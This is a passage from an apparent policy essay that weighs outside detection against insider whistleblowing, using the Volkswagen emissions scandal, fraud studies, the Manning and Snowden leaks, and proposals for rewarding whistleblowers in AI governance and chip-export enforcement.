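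Press reports that the employee "went off script", like The Gazette's, therefore agree with what Volkswagen admitted. Insurance Journal's *How Regulators Caught Volkswagen's Diesel Deception* (2015) places the confession at a conference in Pacific Grove instead, where a company representative told an EPA official about the deception minutes before he was due to speak. Volkswagen may well have told the two agencies separately. According to the agreed facts, the first disclosure to any American regulator took place in El Monte.

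CARB would probably have discovered the defeat device without the employee's admission, though perhaps not for many months. The admission ended more than a year of false explanations, and the company formally confessed fifteen days later. But the meeting in El Monte would not have happened without the road tests, and the company stood to lose a year's diesel sales. Prosecutors also allege that as early as May 2014 a manager had told an executive to assume that the authorities would test for a defeat device.

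Regulators found a defeat device in Volkswagen's larger diesel engines, developed by its subsidiary Audi, before the company admitted to it. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 models with these engines until Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem as the smaller ones. Audi's staff gave a false assurance in March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. In November the EPA announced that it had found the device. Volkswagen denied it that day, but Audi admitted it seventeen days later. By the time they found the device, though, the regulators knew from Volkswagen's earlier confession about the smaller engines what sort of software to look for.

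The case also counts against relying on insiders. Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006, and that November a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 cars began to break down, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on ordinary roads. Two supervisors told them to destroy the document they had used to explain this. Engineers raised concerns again before a 2013 change that let the software check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. All these objections stayed inside the company, and nobody told American regulators until August 2015, after Volkswagen and its subsidiaries had sold about 585,000 of the cars.

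The outside discovery may nevertheless have begun with an insider, one of Volkswagen's suppliers. *EU officials were VW whistleblowers* (2015) reports that Mary Nichols, who ran CARB, told a German magazine that European Union officials had tipped off the ICCT about possible cheating. The magazine added that the supplier had told the European Commission about the cheating in 2011, and that the Commission had failed to act. But the ICCT gives a more general reason for its tests, and the claim about the supplier rests on one magazine's report. Even if the claim is true, the supplier's warning achieved nothing for at least two years, until somebody measured the exhaust.

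### Who exposes corporate fraud

The Chernobyl and Volkswagen cases are famous partly because outsiders detected them, so they can't show how often outsiders detect concealed harms. The best counts of who exposes such harms cover fraud.

Dyck and colleagues studied every reported fraud between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets to find out who had exposed each one. In their 2007 draft, employees had revealed 19% of the frauds, only slightly more than industry regulators, at 16%. The media and auditors had each revealed 14%, and the SEC 6%. People appointed to look for fraud accounted for just over a third of the cases. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010 kept the general conclusion that detection "takes a village". Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern partly by who has access to information and partly by who gains money or reputation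 from speaking up.

These figures support the case for outside detection, but less than they seem to. Auditors are not employees, but companies give them access to their books, so they are more like AI's outside evaluators than like a Swedish radiation monitor. Some of the journalists may have started from a tip by an employee who wanted to stay anonymous, which would make the 19% credited to employees too low. The figures also credit each fraud only to whoever revealed it, so an employee may get credit for a fraud that auditors would have found a month later.

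A much larger survey seems to point the other way. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025 in 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of them, and internal audit, the next most common method, uncovered 15%. Readers often take a figure like 43% to be the share that whistleblowing employees expose.

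Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, but anyone can send a tip. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%, so employees' tips uncovered about 24% of the cases. Another 14% of tips were anonymous, and if employees sent all of those, their share of the cases would rise to about 30%. Both figures are above the 19% in Dyck and colleagues' draft, but the gap is far smaller than the one between the headline numbers.

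Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the kind of fraud. ACFE studies fraud by people who abuse their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. About 90% of its cases involved stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and only 6% involved false financial statements. The median loss was $104,000. The employer is the victim in these cases and wants to know, so an employee who reports a colleague for falsifying invoices is helping the company. Among whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel, the most common choice was to tell their direct supervisor (32%), but at Volkswagen the supervisors already knew about the cheating.

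The two studies also collected their cases differently. ACFE's members submitted frauds they had investigated, and somebody had told the media in only 1% of them. Dyck and colleagues included only frauds that had become public. The ACFE study therefore mostly measures how employers discover fraud against them, while the Dyck study measures how the public finds out about fraud at large companies.

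The study by Dyck and colleagues is the better guide to cases where an organisation is hiding harm that it caused. But it covered large American companies, whose accounts auditors, regulators and reporters follow unusually closely. Fewer people watch a small private company or a secret government programme, so employees might reveal a much larger share of the harms that come to light there, even if each employee is no more likely to speak.

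### The harms that nobody found

These figures all leave out harms that nobody detected. This limits both ACFE's survey and Dyck and colleagues' study, and ACFE concedes that the true extent of fraud "may never be fully measurable". Its members guess that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year, which would be more than $5.5 trillion worldwide, while losses in the survey's cases totalled about $3.4 billion. The difference between the two numbers doesn't measure undetected fraud, because the first is an opinion and the second covers a small sample of known cases.

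Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose there are 100 concealed harms, and 50 of them leave traces that outsiders could find. Outsiders find 40 of those, and employees reveal 10 of the other 50. A researcher who counts the known cases will report that outsiders exposed 80% of them. Now suppose that 500 harms leave no outside trace instead of 50, while outsiders still find 40 harms and employees still reveal 10. The researcher will again report 80%, but outsiders have found only 40 of 550 harms, or about 7%.

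The claim that outside detection finds most concealed harms may be true of known cases but badly wrong about all concealed harms, including those still undiscovered. In 2013, Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software had been on American roads for about four years and a good number of engineers knew about it, yet any list of known corporate frauds would have left it out.

Defenders of outside detection can fairly answer that if a harm is still hidden, outsiders missed it and no insider succeeded in revealing it. In the second invented case, employees exposed only 10 (2%) of the 500 harms that left no outside trace. Many hidden harms would therefore count against both routes and give no reason to think that insiders catch more.

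I think the answer works against anyone who claims that insiders are a reliable safeguard.

The case for outside detection does not refute the narrower claim that some harms come out only through insiders. The ten harms that employees revealed would otherwise have stayed hidden, no matter how many employees kept quiet about the rest.

Random checks can solve part of the problem. If a regulator picks cars at random and tests them on the road, the share that fail gives an estimate of how many cars exceed the limit, including models that nobody suspected. The West Virginia engineers tested three cars, far too few for such an estimate. The method also requires a full list of what to sample and the right to examine anything selected. A regulator can get both for cars on sale, but foreign governments had neither for Soviet laboratories.

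## The case against leaking secrets, and what followed Manning and Snowden

Nobody outside a government can pull files at random from its classified networks, the way a regulator can take a car off the road and test it. Twice in the early 2010s, an insider copied such files in bulk for publication. In 2010 Chelsea Manning (named as Bradley in court papers of the time), a junior Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret material. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents from the agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States.

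The American government charged Manning and Snowden under the Espionage Act and said that both had done grave damage. Their leaks also led to diplomatic protests, court rulings and new laws. Whether the leaks did more harm than good depends on how much of the claimed damage occurred and how many of the reforms would have happened anyway.

### The argument for secrecy

Officials' first argument against leaks is that secrecy protects people. A military report may name a villager who told American soldiers where a bomb was buried and who never agreed to be named publicly. The report may also show how soldiers respond to an attack. *Prosecution, Defense in Manning Case Make Closing Arguments* (Vergun, 2013) describes how Major Ashden Fein, the prosecutor at Manning's court-martial, compared the battlefield reports to a "playbook". An enemy who read them could work out the Army's tactics and devise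 countermeasures.

Secrecy also protects lawful operations. A government may legally intercept a hostile army's messages, but the interception stops working once the army learns of it, and a leaker can't tell the public without telling the army too. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) pointed out that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean intelligence services could read everything Snowden made public. The review is the fullest official case against him, and the committee adopted it unanimously, according to its *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016).

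Officials also doubt that a leaker can judge what is safe to release. One analyst sees only a small part of an operation and may not know which dull details would help an enemy. Manning sent WikiLeaks some 470,000 battlefield reports about three months after arriving in Iraq. Reading each one for a minute would have taken nearly a thousand eight-hour days. The committee thought even Snowden probably didn't know everything in the 1.5 million documents it says he removed.

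Finally, officials say that leakers have lawful alternatives. According to the committee, Snowden could have gone to several inspectors general or to the intelligence committees of Congress, anonymously if he feared retaliation. He said he had raised his concerns with more than ten NSA officials, but the committee found no evidence that he had. It did find an email asking whether executive orders rank equally with statutes, and a complaint that a training test was rigged. On this argument, a democracy has already chosen who may declassify information, and an employee who promised to keep secrets has no right to overrule them. AI companies make a similar argument to their staff about commercial secrets.

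American officials also focused on the motives of both leakers. Fein told the court, "He was not a whistleblower, he was a traitor" (ABC News, *Prosecution Calls Bradley Manning an Anarchist and Traitor*, 2013). Fein said Manning wanted fame, while her lawyer, David Coombs, described a naive soldier who hoped to start a debate about the wars. The House committee called Snowden a disgruntled employee and a "serial exaggerator and fabricator". A leaker's character matters when the public has to rely on the leaker's word or judgement, but it doesn't change whether a genuine document is accurate.

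### What Manning sent to WikiLeaks

The Army's appeal court set out the facts of the leak in its 2018 ruling, *United States v. Manning*, available on FindLaw. Manning copied the battlefield reports onto a disc at work, moved them to a memory card, and uploaded them in January 2010 while on leave in Maryland. In a covering note she told WikiLeaks that the files no longer contained anything that would identify sources. She also suggested waiting 90 to 180 days to work out how to publish them safely.

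Over the next few months she sent a video of a helicopter attack, a report on an airstrike and some 700 assessments of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. She also used an unauthorised program to copy about 250,000 State Department cables, the messages that embassies exchange with Washington. She sometimes searched for items that WikiLeaks had requested on its website, which suggests that she was not choosing only documents that showed wrongdoing.

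Coombs argued that Manning had been selective, because she could have taken far more from a network holding millions of documents. But she took whole databases, which left the publishers to sort the contents. She told the court-martial that she had first approached the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, without success.

WikiLeaks gave the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and *Der Spiegel* early access to the Afghan reports. In July 2010 it published about 76,000 of them and held back about 15,000 as too risky, but the published reports still contained Afghan names. WikiLeaks removed names much more aggressively from the Iraq reports that October. From November it released the cables in small batches, after newspapers had removed the names of vulnerable people. In September 2011 it published all the cables unredacted. By then an encrypted copy of the whole archive was circulating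 online, and a book by two *Guardian* journalists had included a password to it.

The documents contained evidence of civilian casualties and of alleged torture by Iraqi officers, according to Vice's *Chelsea Manning Leaks Barely Affected US, Classified Report Says*. The helicopter video showed a 2007 attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. Reuters knew its staff were dead and had requested the video under freedom of information law, but the military had not released it. Iraq Body Count, a group that tallies deaths from press reports and other records, estimated that the Iraq files contained about 15,000 civilian deaths missing from its own count. People in Iraq knew about these deaths when they happened, but the files added dates, places and proof that the Army had recorded them.

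A strike in Yemen shows more precisely what the leak added. In December 2009 missiles killed dozens of civilians at al-Majala, and the Yemeni government said its own forces were responsible. In June 2010 Amnesty International, a human rights organisation, published photographs of wreckage from an American cruise missile. One of the leaked cables, published later that year, added proof that the two governments had agreed to lie about such strikes. It described a meeting at which Yemen's president promised an American general that he would keep claiming them as Yemen's own.

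### What harm Manning's leak did

Admiral Mike Mullen, then the country's highest-ranking military officer, warned that the leak might already have led to the death of a soldier or an Afghan family. The Pentagon set up a task force to find out, and its leader, Brigadier General Robert Carr, testified at Manning's sentencing in July 2013. Courthouse News' *Military Fails to Link Leaks With Any Deaths* reports that Carr had never heard of anyone dying because the Afghan reports named them. The Taliban claimed to have executed an informant named in the documents, but his name was not in them.

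This doesn't prove that nobody died. American officials may not have heard what happened to a villager in Taliban territory, and they said their own efforts to limit the damage had kept people safe. But in the three years before Manning's sentencing, the government had strong reason to look for a victim.

Carr did describe a real danger. According to CNN (2013), he said the documents identified about 900 Afghans in some way, so Manning was wrong to assure WikiLeaks that the files were clean. On cross-examination he conceded that none of the reports labelled these people as intelligence sources, that some had died before the leak, and that others were insurgents.

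Carr also testified that publication revealed tactics, strained relations with some allies and led some Afghans to stop cooperating, according to Reason's *Retired General at Manning Trial*. He told the court that the leak had endangered American troops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manning’s disclosures imperiled U.S. troops, ex-general says* (2013). The evidence on tactics was mixed. A defence witness from the Army's centre for studying battlefield lessons had testified that the military changed nothing on the ground after the reports appeared, according to Courthouse News.

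The task force had reached a milder conclusion in private. In its secret 2011 report, which BuzzFeed News obtained six years later, it predicted with high confidence that the leak would have no direct personal effect on American leaders in Iraq. It also expected no "significant impact" on operations in Afghanistan. The Independent rightly warned readers not to take this as a finding of no harm, since the task force still thought the leak could seriously harm informants and Afghan civilians. Robert Gates, who was secretary of defence when the documents appeared, called the alarm over them "fairly significantly overwrought".

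The courts never settled whether Manning's leaks caused harm. Prosecutors linked the documents to al-Qaeda by citing material that American forces had seized from Osama bin Laden's house, evidence mentioned in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bradley Manning trial closing arguments ask*. The judge acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy but convicted her under the Espionage Act, which covers information that could injure the United States and does not require proof that it did. Manning apologised at sentencing and received 35 years. Her lawyers argued in *Manning Filed Brief* that the judge had relied on speculative harm. They dropped that point as moot after President Barack Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, so the appeal court did not rule on it.

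Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to an Espionage Act charge in 2024. According to The Star's *US calls Julian Assange actions dangerous even as judge notes no victims* (2024), the judge remarked that the government had identified no personal victim, and she inferred that the publication had caused no known physical injury. The State Department still maintained that it had put people at risk. Both statements can be true. The leak exposed several hundred people to danger, but after fourteen years nobody has shown publicly that any of them was physically harmed because of it.

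### How governments reacted to the cables

A reaction is easiest to link to a leak when the government or court responsible gave the leak as its reason. If the only evidence is that the government or court acted soon afterwards, other causes need checking first.

The clearest reaction came from Ecuador, which in April 2011 expelled the American ambassador, Heather Hodges, over a cable in which she alleged police corruption and suggested that President Rafael Correa had known about it. The United States expelled Ecuador's ambassador in return. In Mexico, President Felipe Calderón complained publicly about cables that criticised his army, and the American ambassador, Carlos Pascual, resigned in March 2011. Washington also called its ambassador to Libya home for some months after newspapers printed an embassy description of Muammar Gaddafi's personal habits, though he kept his post. All three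 ambassadors had reported candidly, and Hodges and Pascual lost their posts for it. Their cables were useful to their own government, and only the one from Ecuador alleged serious wrongdoing, by Ecuadorians. They are good evidence for officials' view that diplomacy needs some privacy.

The link to Iraq is weaker. A 2008 agreement between the American and Iraqi governments required American troops to leave by the end of 2011. The two governments discussed letting some troops stay, but Washington insisted on immunity from Iraqi courts. In late August 2011 WikiLeaks released a cable containing a United Nations investigator's letter about a 2006 raid in the town of Ishaqi. The letter alleged that American soldiers had handcuffed and shot at least ten people, including children, before an airstrike destroyed the house. Iraq said it would reopen its inquiry, and in October its political leaders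 refused immunity.

Press reports at the time said the cable had strained the talks. But Iraqis already had well-known reasons to refuse, including the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and the killing of 17 civilians by American security contractors in Baghdad in 2007. The troops would also leave by default if Iraqi politicians did nothing. The cable probably made a concession harder to defend, but there is no good evidence that Iraq would have granted one without it.

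People disagree most about whether the leaks helped cause the revolt in Tunisia. In November 2010 a Tunisian website, Nawaat, began publishing cables in which American diplomats described the greed of President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali's family. Mohamed Bouazizi, a street seller, set himself on fire in December after officials confiscated his goods, and Ben Ali fled the country in January. Amnesty International later counted the leaks among the catalysts of the revolt. Many Tunisians replied that they had known about the corruption for years because they lived with it, and that the protests began over unemployment and police abuse in a poor inland town. The cables may have shown protesters that Washington, too, had a low opinion of Ben Ali. Nobody can measure how much that mattered, and the other causes are enough to explain the revolt.

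### What Snowden gave to journalists

According to the House committee, Snowden began mass downloads in July 2012 from the NSA's internal network and another top-secret network that all American intelligence agencies share. He contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald that December and the film-maker Laura Poitras in January 2013, then flew to Hong Kong in May and met them there. He also gave documents to Barton Gellman, who wrote for the *Washington Post*.

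He left the choice of what to print to these journalists and their editors. By August 2016 the press had published or mentioned fewer than one in a thousand of the documents he removed, or fewer than 1,500. Editors consulted officials before publishing many of the stories and held back material. The *Guardian* and the *Post* at first printed only a few of the 41 slides in a presentation on Prism, a programme for obtaining foreigners' messages from American internet companies. Editors sometimes made mistakes. In 2014 the *New York Times* posted online a badly redacted document that exposed an NSA employee's name.

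The first story, on 5 June 2013, reproduced a secret court order that made the phone company Verizon hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The NSA collected the numbers, times and lengths of the calls but not what people said. Later stories described British interception of traffic on undersea cables and NSA spying on the leaders of Brazil and Germany.

Some outsiders had suspected the phone programme for years. *USA Today* reported in 2006 that the NSA was collecting Americans' call records, but the government didn't confirm it, and people who sued struggled to prove they had been monitored. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a related surveillance law for that reason. Four months later the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, was able to sue over the phone programme using the order as evidence.

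The leak also revealed operations that few Americans would object to. For instance, Snowden told a Hong Kong newspaper about American hacking of targets in China, which was ordinary foreign espionage and did not threaten Americans' privacy. The committee said that most of the documents he took concerned military, defence and intelligence matters unrelated to privacy. As far as is publicly known, most of those documents remain unpublished.

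The committee's evidence of damage is harder to assess than the evidence about Manning because censors blacked out nearly all the examples in its review before release. In the legible parts, the committee says that the leaks ended some streams of intelligence that had saved American lives, and that repairs had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars and would eventually cost billions. The Pentagon identified 13 high-risk issues from the documents. Eight concerned military capabilities, and troops would be at greater risk in a future war if Russia or China had those files. The committee had not publicly established that either country had them. It cited a Russian politician's remark that Snowden had shared intelligence, which Snowden denied.

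The committee also chose not to interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid disrupting a possible prosecution, and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with his colleagues. Its report states flatly that he never earned a high-school equivalency certificate, yet a footnote mentions an associate who claimed to have seen official records showing that he did. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reports that Snowden and others rejected the committee's conclusions. A reviewer in Common Dreams (2016) called the committee's summary "aggressively dishonest". These faults weaken the account of Snowden's character more than the claim of damage, which came from the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. They may have been right about the damage, but no court has tested their evidence, because Snowden has lived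 in Russia since June 2013 and has never stood trial.

Officials had also exaggerated what the phone programme achieved. Soon after the first stories, the NSA's director said that surveillance had helped disrupt more than 50 terrorist plots, but he later accepted that the phone records had been important in only one or two cases. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined classified files on the programme. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

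### Whether an official channel would have worked

The committee is right that Snowden could have approached Congress lawfully, but its account of his legal protection is less reassuring. It says the main whistleblower law for intelligence staff covered contractors like him but did not explicitly forbid reprisals, and it relies on a Defense Department regulation to fill that gap. It adds that a change to another law removed protection from intelligence contractors in July 2013, a month after the first stories.

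Even a fully protected report would have had little chance of ending the phone programme, because the people who would have received it already knew about the programme. The intelligence committees had received briefings on it, and a secret court had repeatedly approved it. Two senators on the intelligence committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, had warned since 2011 that the government's interpretation of the law would shock Americans, but secrecy rules stopped them from explaining how. In March 2013, the director of national intelligence answered no when Wyden asked him at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans.

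Official channels can deal with an employee who breaks the agency's rules, or with a programme its overseers don't know about, but they offer much less to someone who objects to a policy the overseers have approved in secret. The committee itself observed that Snowden disagreed with the programmes on policy and constitutional grounds. Procedures designed for reporting violations are poorly suited to such objections.

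This reply works only for the domestic programmes. It doesn't justify revealing the hacking of Chinese computers, which no court has found unlawful and which Snowden had no special authority to stop. It also doesn't settle Manning's case. She said in private messages that a superior had dismissed her concerns about Iraqi police arresting people for printing a critical pamphlet. But she could still have taken evidence of abuse to an inspector general or Congress before sending the databases to WikiLeaks.

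### How governments and courts reacted to Snowden

Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, called off a state visit to Washington planned for October 2013 after Brazilian television reported that the NSA had intercepted her communications. Her government cited the spying as the reason, so the leak clearly led to the cancellation. The government called it a postponement, but the state visit never took place. Rousseff did make a working trip in 2015.

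At the United Nations that September, Rousseff called for international rules on surveillance. Germany joined her effort after reports in October that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In December the General Assembly adopted their resolution 68/167, on privacy in the digital age, without a vote. The resolution also clearly resulted from the leaks, but its effect was small. It asked states to review their surveillance practices but did not bind them. The United States and its closest intelligence partners had also persuaded the sponsors to soften a passage that linked foreign surveillance to human rights violations.

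European judges went further. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, relied on Snowden's documents to complain to Ireland's data protection regulator that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. The regulator rejected the complaint, and the case reached the EU's highest court. In October 2015 the court struck down Safe Harbour, an arrangement that thousands of companies used to move Europeans' data to the United States. It held that the European Commission had approved the arrangement without properly establishing that American law protected the data, and it did not rule on what the NSA had done. The flaw in the Commission's decision dated from 2000, so someone might have challenged it eventually, but Schrems's case came from the leak.

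A US federal appeals court in New York ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. The following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the programme but left Prism largely unchanged. Phone companies keep the call records and must search them when a court approves a specific request. The law behind the programme was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so Congress would have had to vote that year anyway. But it had renewed the same law in 2011, when the public didn't know about the programme, and the leak is the obvious reason for the different result.

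Privacy groups also challenged Britain's interception of undersea cables after reading about it in Snowden's documents. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* that the old British system had violated the right to privacy. No independent body had approved the warrants, and applications had not described the kinds of search terms that analysts would use. The judges accepted bulk interception provided it had proper safeguards. Britain had already replaced the system in 2016 with a law that openly authorised bulk interception and required judges to approve the warrants.

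The reforms that followed Snowden are much easier to trace to a leak than the upheavals in Iraq and Tunisia that people attribute to Manning, because courts, unlike crowds and parliaments, have to give reasons and name the evidence. This difference is a poor guide to which leak mattered more, since the evidence from Tunisia would probably look much as it does now even if Manning's cables did influence events there.

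### Selective and bulk publication

Snowden and Manning both copied far more documents than they could have read, though people often say that he leaked selectively and she leaked in bulk. The difference was in how much the recipients published. Snowden's journalists had published fewer than 1,500 documents after three years, while WikiLeaks eventually published the whole archive of cables.

Selective publication answers much of the argument that leaks expose names and tactics, because editors can weigh each document and ask officials about it. But copying the documents still causes harm. The Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million of Snowden's documents as a precaution because it couldn't be sure who had them, and it would have had to do so even if the journalists had published only the Verizon order. The spread of the password to the cables shows that a secret archive can be exposed when several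 people hold it, even if all of them intend to protect it.

Publishing leaked documents in bulk has benefits that publishing a selection can't provide. Iraq Body Count needed the whole set of Iraq reports to find deaths missing from its records. An editor in New York choosing stories would have had no reason to print thousands of routine entries about one or two deaths each. Readers in a small country may also care about cables that foreign newspapers ignore.

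These benefits depend on a complete set of records but seldom on names. WikiLeaks published the Iraq reports heavily redacted, without the lists of identifiable people that had made the Afghan release dangerous, and they still supported the casualty count. The full release of the cables in 2011 is harder to defend. WikiLeaks said the material was already circulating, but the newspapers that had worked with it condemned its decision to publish unredacted names where anyone could search for them.

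### Why no treaty limits espionage

Neither leak led to a binding treaty against spying, though both angered many governments. Reforms came mainly where a law already existed and somebody had the power to enforce it. Schrems could rely on Europe's charter of rights, and the American Civil Liberties Union could rely on the limits in a statute. Snowden gave them the proof they had lacked of what the agencies were doing.

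Governments that complained about American spying had no comparable law to invoke. International law protects embassies and their correspondence, but it has no general ban on peacetime espionage. A new ban would need the consent of the countries that spy the most and would lose the most from it. Germany asked the United States for a mutual no-spying agreement after the report about Merkel's phone, and Washington refused.

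The protesting governments also had their own intelligence agencies to protect. Merkel said that spying among friends was unacceptable, but in 2015 Germans learned that their foreign intelligence service had spied on European allies. The German parliament responded in 2016 with a law that regulated such spying but allowed much of it to continue. Governments could satisfy angry voters with domestic rules like these while keeping their own spies and their access to American intelligence.

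A ban would also be extremely hard to check. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades, even though weapons work needs buildings, equipment and thousands of staff. Intercepting messages leaves far less for an inspector to find, and no government would let foreigners examine its intelligence agency's computers. The agency's own employees would be the people most likely to know of a violation, and telling another country about it would usually mean breaking the same kind of secrecy law that Manning and Snowden broke.

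## The case for making insider reports part of enforcement

Employees who reveal a treaty violation usually break a secrecy law, but governments can change that law. A treaty could require its members to make such reports legal, and a government could also pay for them. Supporters of making insider reports part of enforcement point out how much people now suffer for disclosure. Pasechnik had to leave his country and Manning went to prison. Regulators can't rely on people as unusual as Pasechnik to come forward. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, kept their objections inside the company for years.

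The proposed remedy is to change what ordinary employees stand to gain or lose by speaking. If the law offered them a reward, protection and a safe way to report, enough might come forward for regulators to rely on their reports, much as they rely on auditors. Some companies would then obey the rules because they expected employees to report violations. Beri and Baker think the AI whistleblower office they propose could help enforce domestic AI laws and limits on chip exports, and perhaps later international agreements.

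### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker took their cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The 30 cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields.

Motives were hard to code because whistleblowers have good reason to claim noble ones. Beri compared accounts from several people, considered the incentives of colleagues who had kept quiet, and marked a motive as unclear when the evidence was weak. One person could have several motives.

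| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Money | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Social standing | 1 | 19 | 10 |

At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, but only 7% to 37% had no other motive. At least a third held a grudge, so a regulator that turned away resentful employees would lose many sound reports.

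Payment may still be necessary despite these moral motives. Only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, even though they could claim 15% to 25% of the money recovered. But a reward is mostly meant to persuade people who would otherwise stay silent, and a list of famous whistleblowers leaves those people out.

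Retaliation was often severe. Employers unfairly dismissed 20% to 30% of the whole sample, and at least four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Reporting harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%.

Only four people (13%) tried to stay anonymous. Two of them, Manning and Reality Winner, who leaked to The Intercept, were later identified. The share among all whistleblowers is probably much higher, because someone who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous. Beri and Baker also suspect that some whistleblowers were too distressed to plan carefully.

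In 80% of cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. Where its end date was known, it lasted a median of three years. The mean was about seven years because two cases went on for 26 and 38 years. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, so much of the delay probably came before they knew, or after a first report that achieved nothing. Since half of them reported internally first, a well-known outside office might have saved some of them a failed attempt.

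The dataset can't show which measures would have produced more reports. It includes only successes, nearly three-quarters of them American, and the information on colleagues who stayed silent was too patchy to publish. The dataset gives strong reasons to protect whistleblowers, but the argument for paying them depends on other evidence, mainly experiments and the SEC's record.

### How large a reward must be

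Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. They would pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine and set fines high enough to cancel the profit from breaking the law. They would also ban retaliation, offer witness protection to people facing violence, and accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform. The office receiving the tips would need secure computers, enough staff, publicity, endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and an advice service for employees unsure whether they have seen a violation.

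Their model for rewards is the SEC's programme. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains that the agency must pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The agency reduced eight awards that year for delays in reporting, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. One whistleblower who had helped with an existing investigation received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

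The SEC's whistleblower programme helped generate over $6 billion in penalties in a decade, according to an *Issue Brief* from the AI policy think tank IAPS. The SEC might have won some of those cases without a tip, so the total may overstate how much the programme added.

Beri and Baker think AI employees may need a reward of more than 10% to 30% of the fine, unless the fines are very large. They cite the economist Yehonatan Givati, who found that the best reward rises with the wrongdoer's expected gain and with how much the whistleblower stands to lose. Both could be high in AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The reward must still be smaller than the fine, or a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit.

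Suppose reporting would cost an engineer $5 million in lost pay, and she thinks she has one chance in three of an award. If the award is 30% of the fine, the fine must reach $50 million for her to break even on average. If the award is 10%, the fine must reach $150 million. If a company does something dangerous that breaks no rule, there is no fine from which to pay her an award.

Chip smuggling suits the model better, because the rule is clear and the sums are large. The US Senate has unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, according to the Office of Senator Rounds in *Rounds legislation to prevent smuggling of American semiconductors into China*. The bill would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of collected fines for original information and set up a secure reporting platform at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. It then went to the House, according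 to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. In the House in June, Kean's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026) proposed adding it to a larger bill.

Lawfare reports that several smuggling cases from 2024 involved more than $100 million each. A fine of that size would earn an informant $10 million to $30 million. Outsiders sometimes detect these violations. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to study them, alerted the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to one, and TSMC told the American authorities. By then millions of chips had gone to China. An employee who knew about the orders could have reported them much earlier.

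### False reports

Rewards give people a reason to send false tips as well as true ones. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year and awarded over $60 million to 48 people. But two people sent about 12,000 of those tips, and they had sent over 14,000 the year before. Everyone else sent about 15,000 tips in 2025, up from fewer than 11,000 in 2024.

False tips mostly waste time unless they lead to punishment. The SEC refused awards to 275 people in 2025, and barred five from the programme over frivolous claims. Beri and Baker argue that the more often false reports succeed, the less reason a company has to obey, because it may be fined anyway. Suppose the fine is $100 million, and a company has a 40% chance of paying it if it breaks the rule and a 5% chance if it obeys. Breaking the rule then adds $35 million to its expected fines. If careless investigators raise an obedient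 company's chance of being fined to 30%, breaking the rule adds only $10 million.

An office can guard against this by checking tips properly, which takes staff. Critics of the SEC's programme say it has only 30 to 50 people to sort tens of thousands of tips a year.

Payment may also weaken people's moral reasons for reporting. Beri and Baker concede that experiments on this have had conflicting results, but they think the benefits of rewards outweigh the drawbacks. That seems reasonable for domestic fines, where a company can contest a false accusation in court, but between rival states a false accusation could do harm before anyone had checked it.

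### Whistleblowers in an AI treaty

A state may refuse to limit its own AI development unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how to check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. One such rule might require developers to test whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. A state could cheat by lying about the computing it declares or by hiding other computing.

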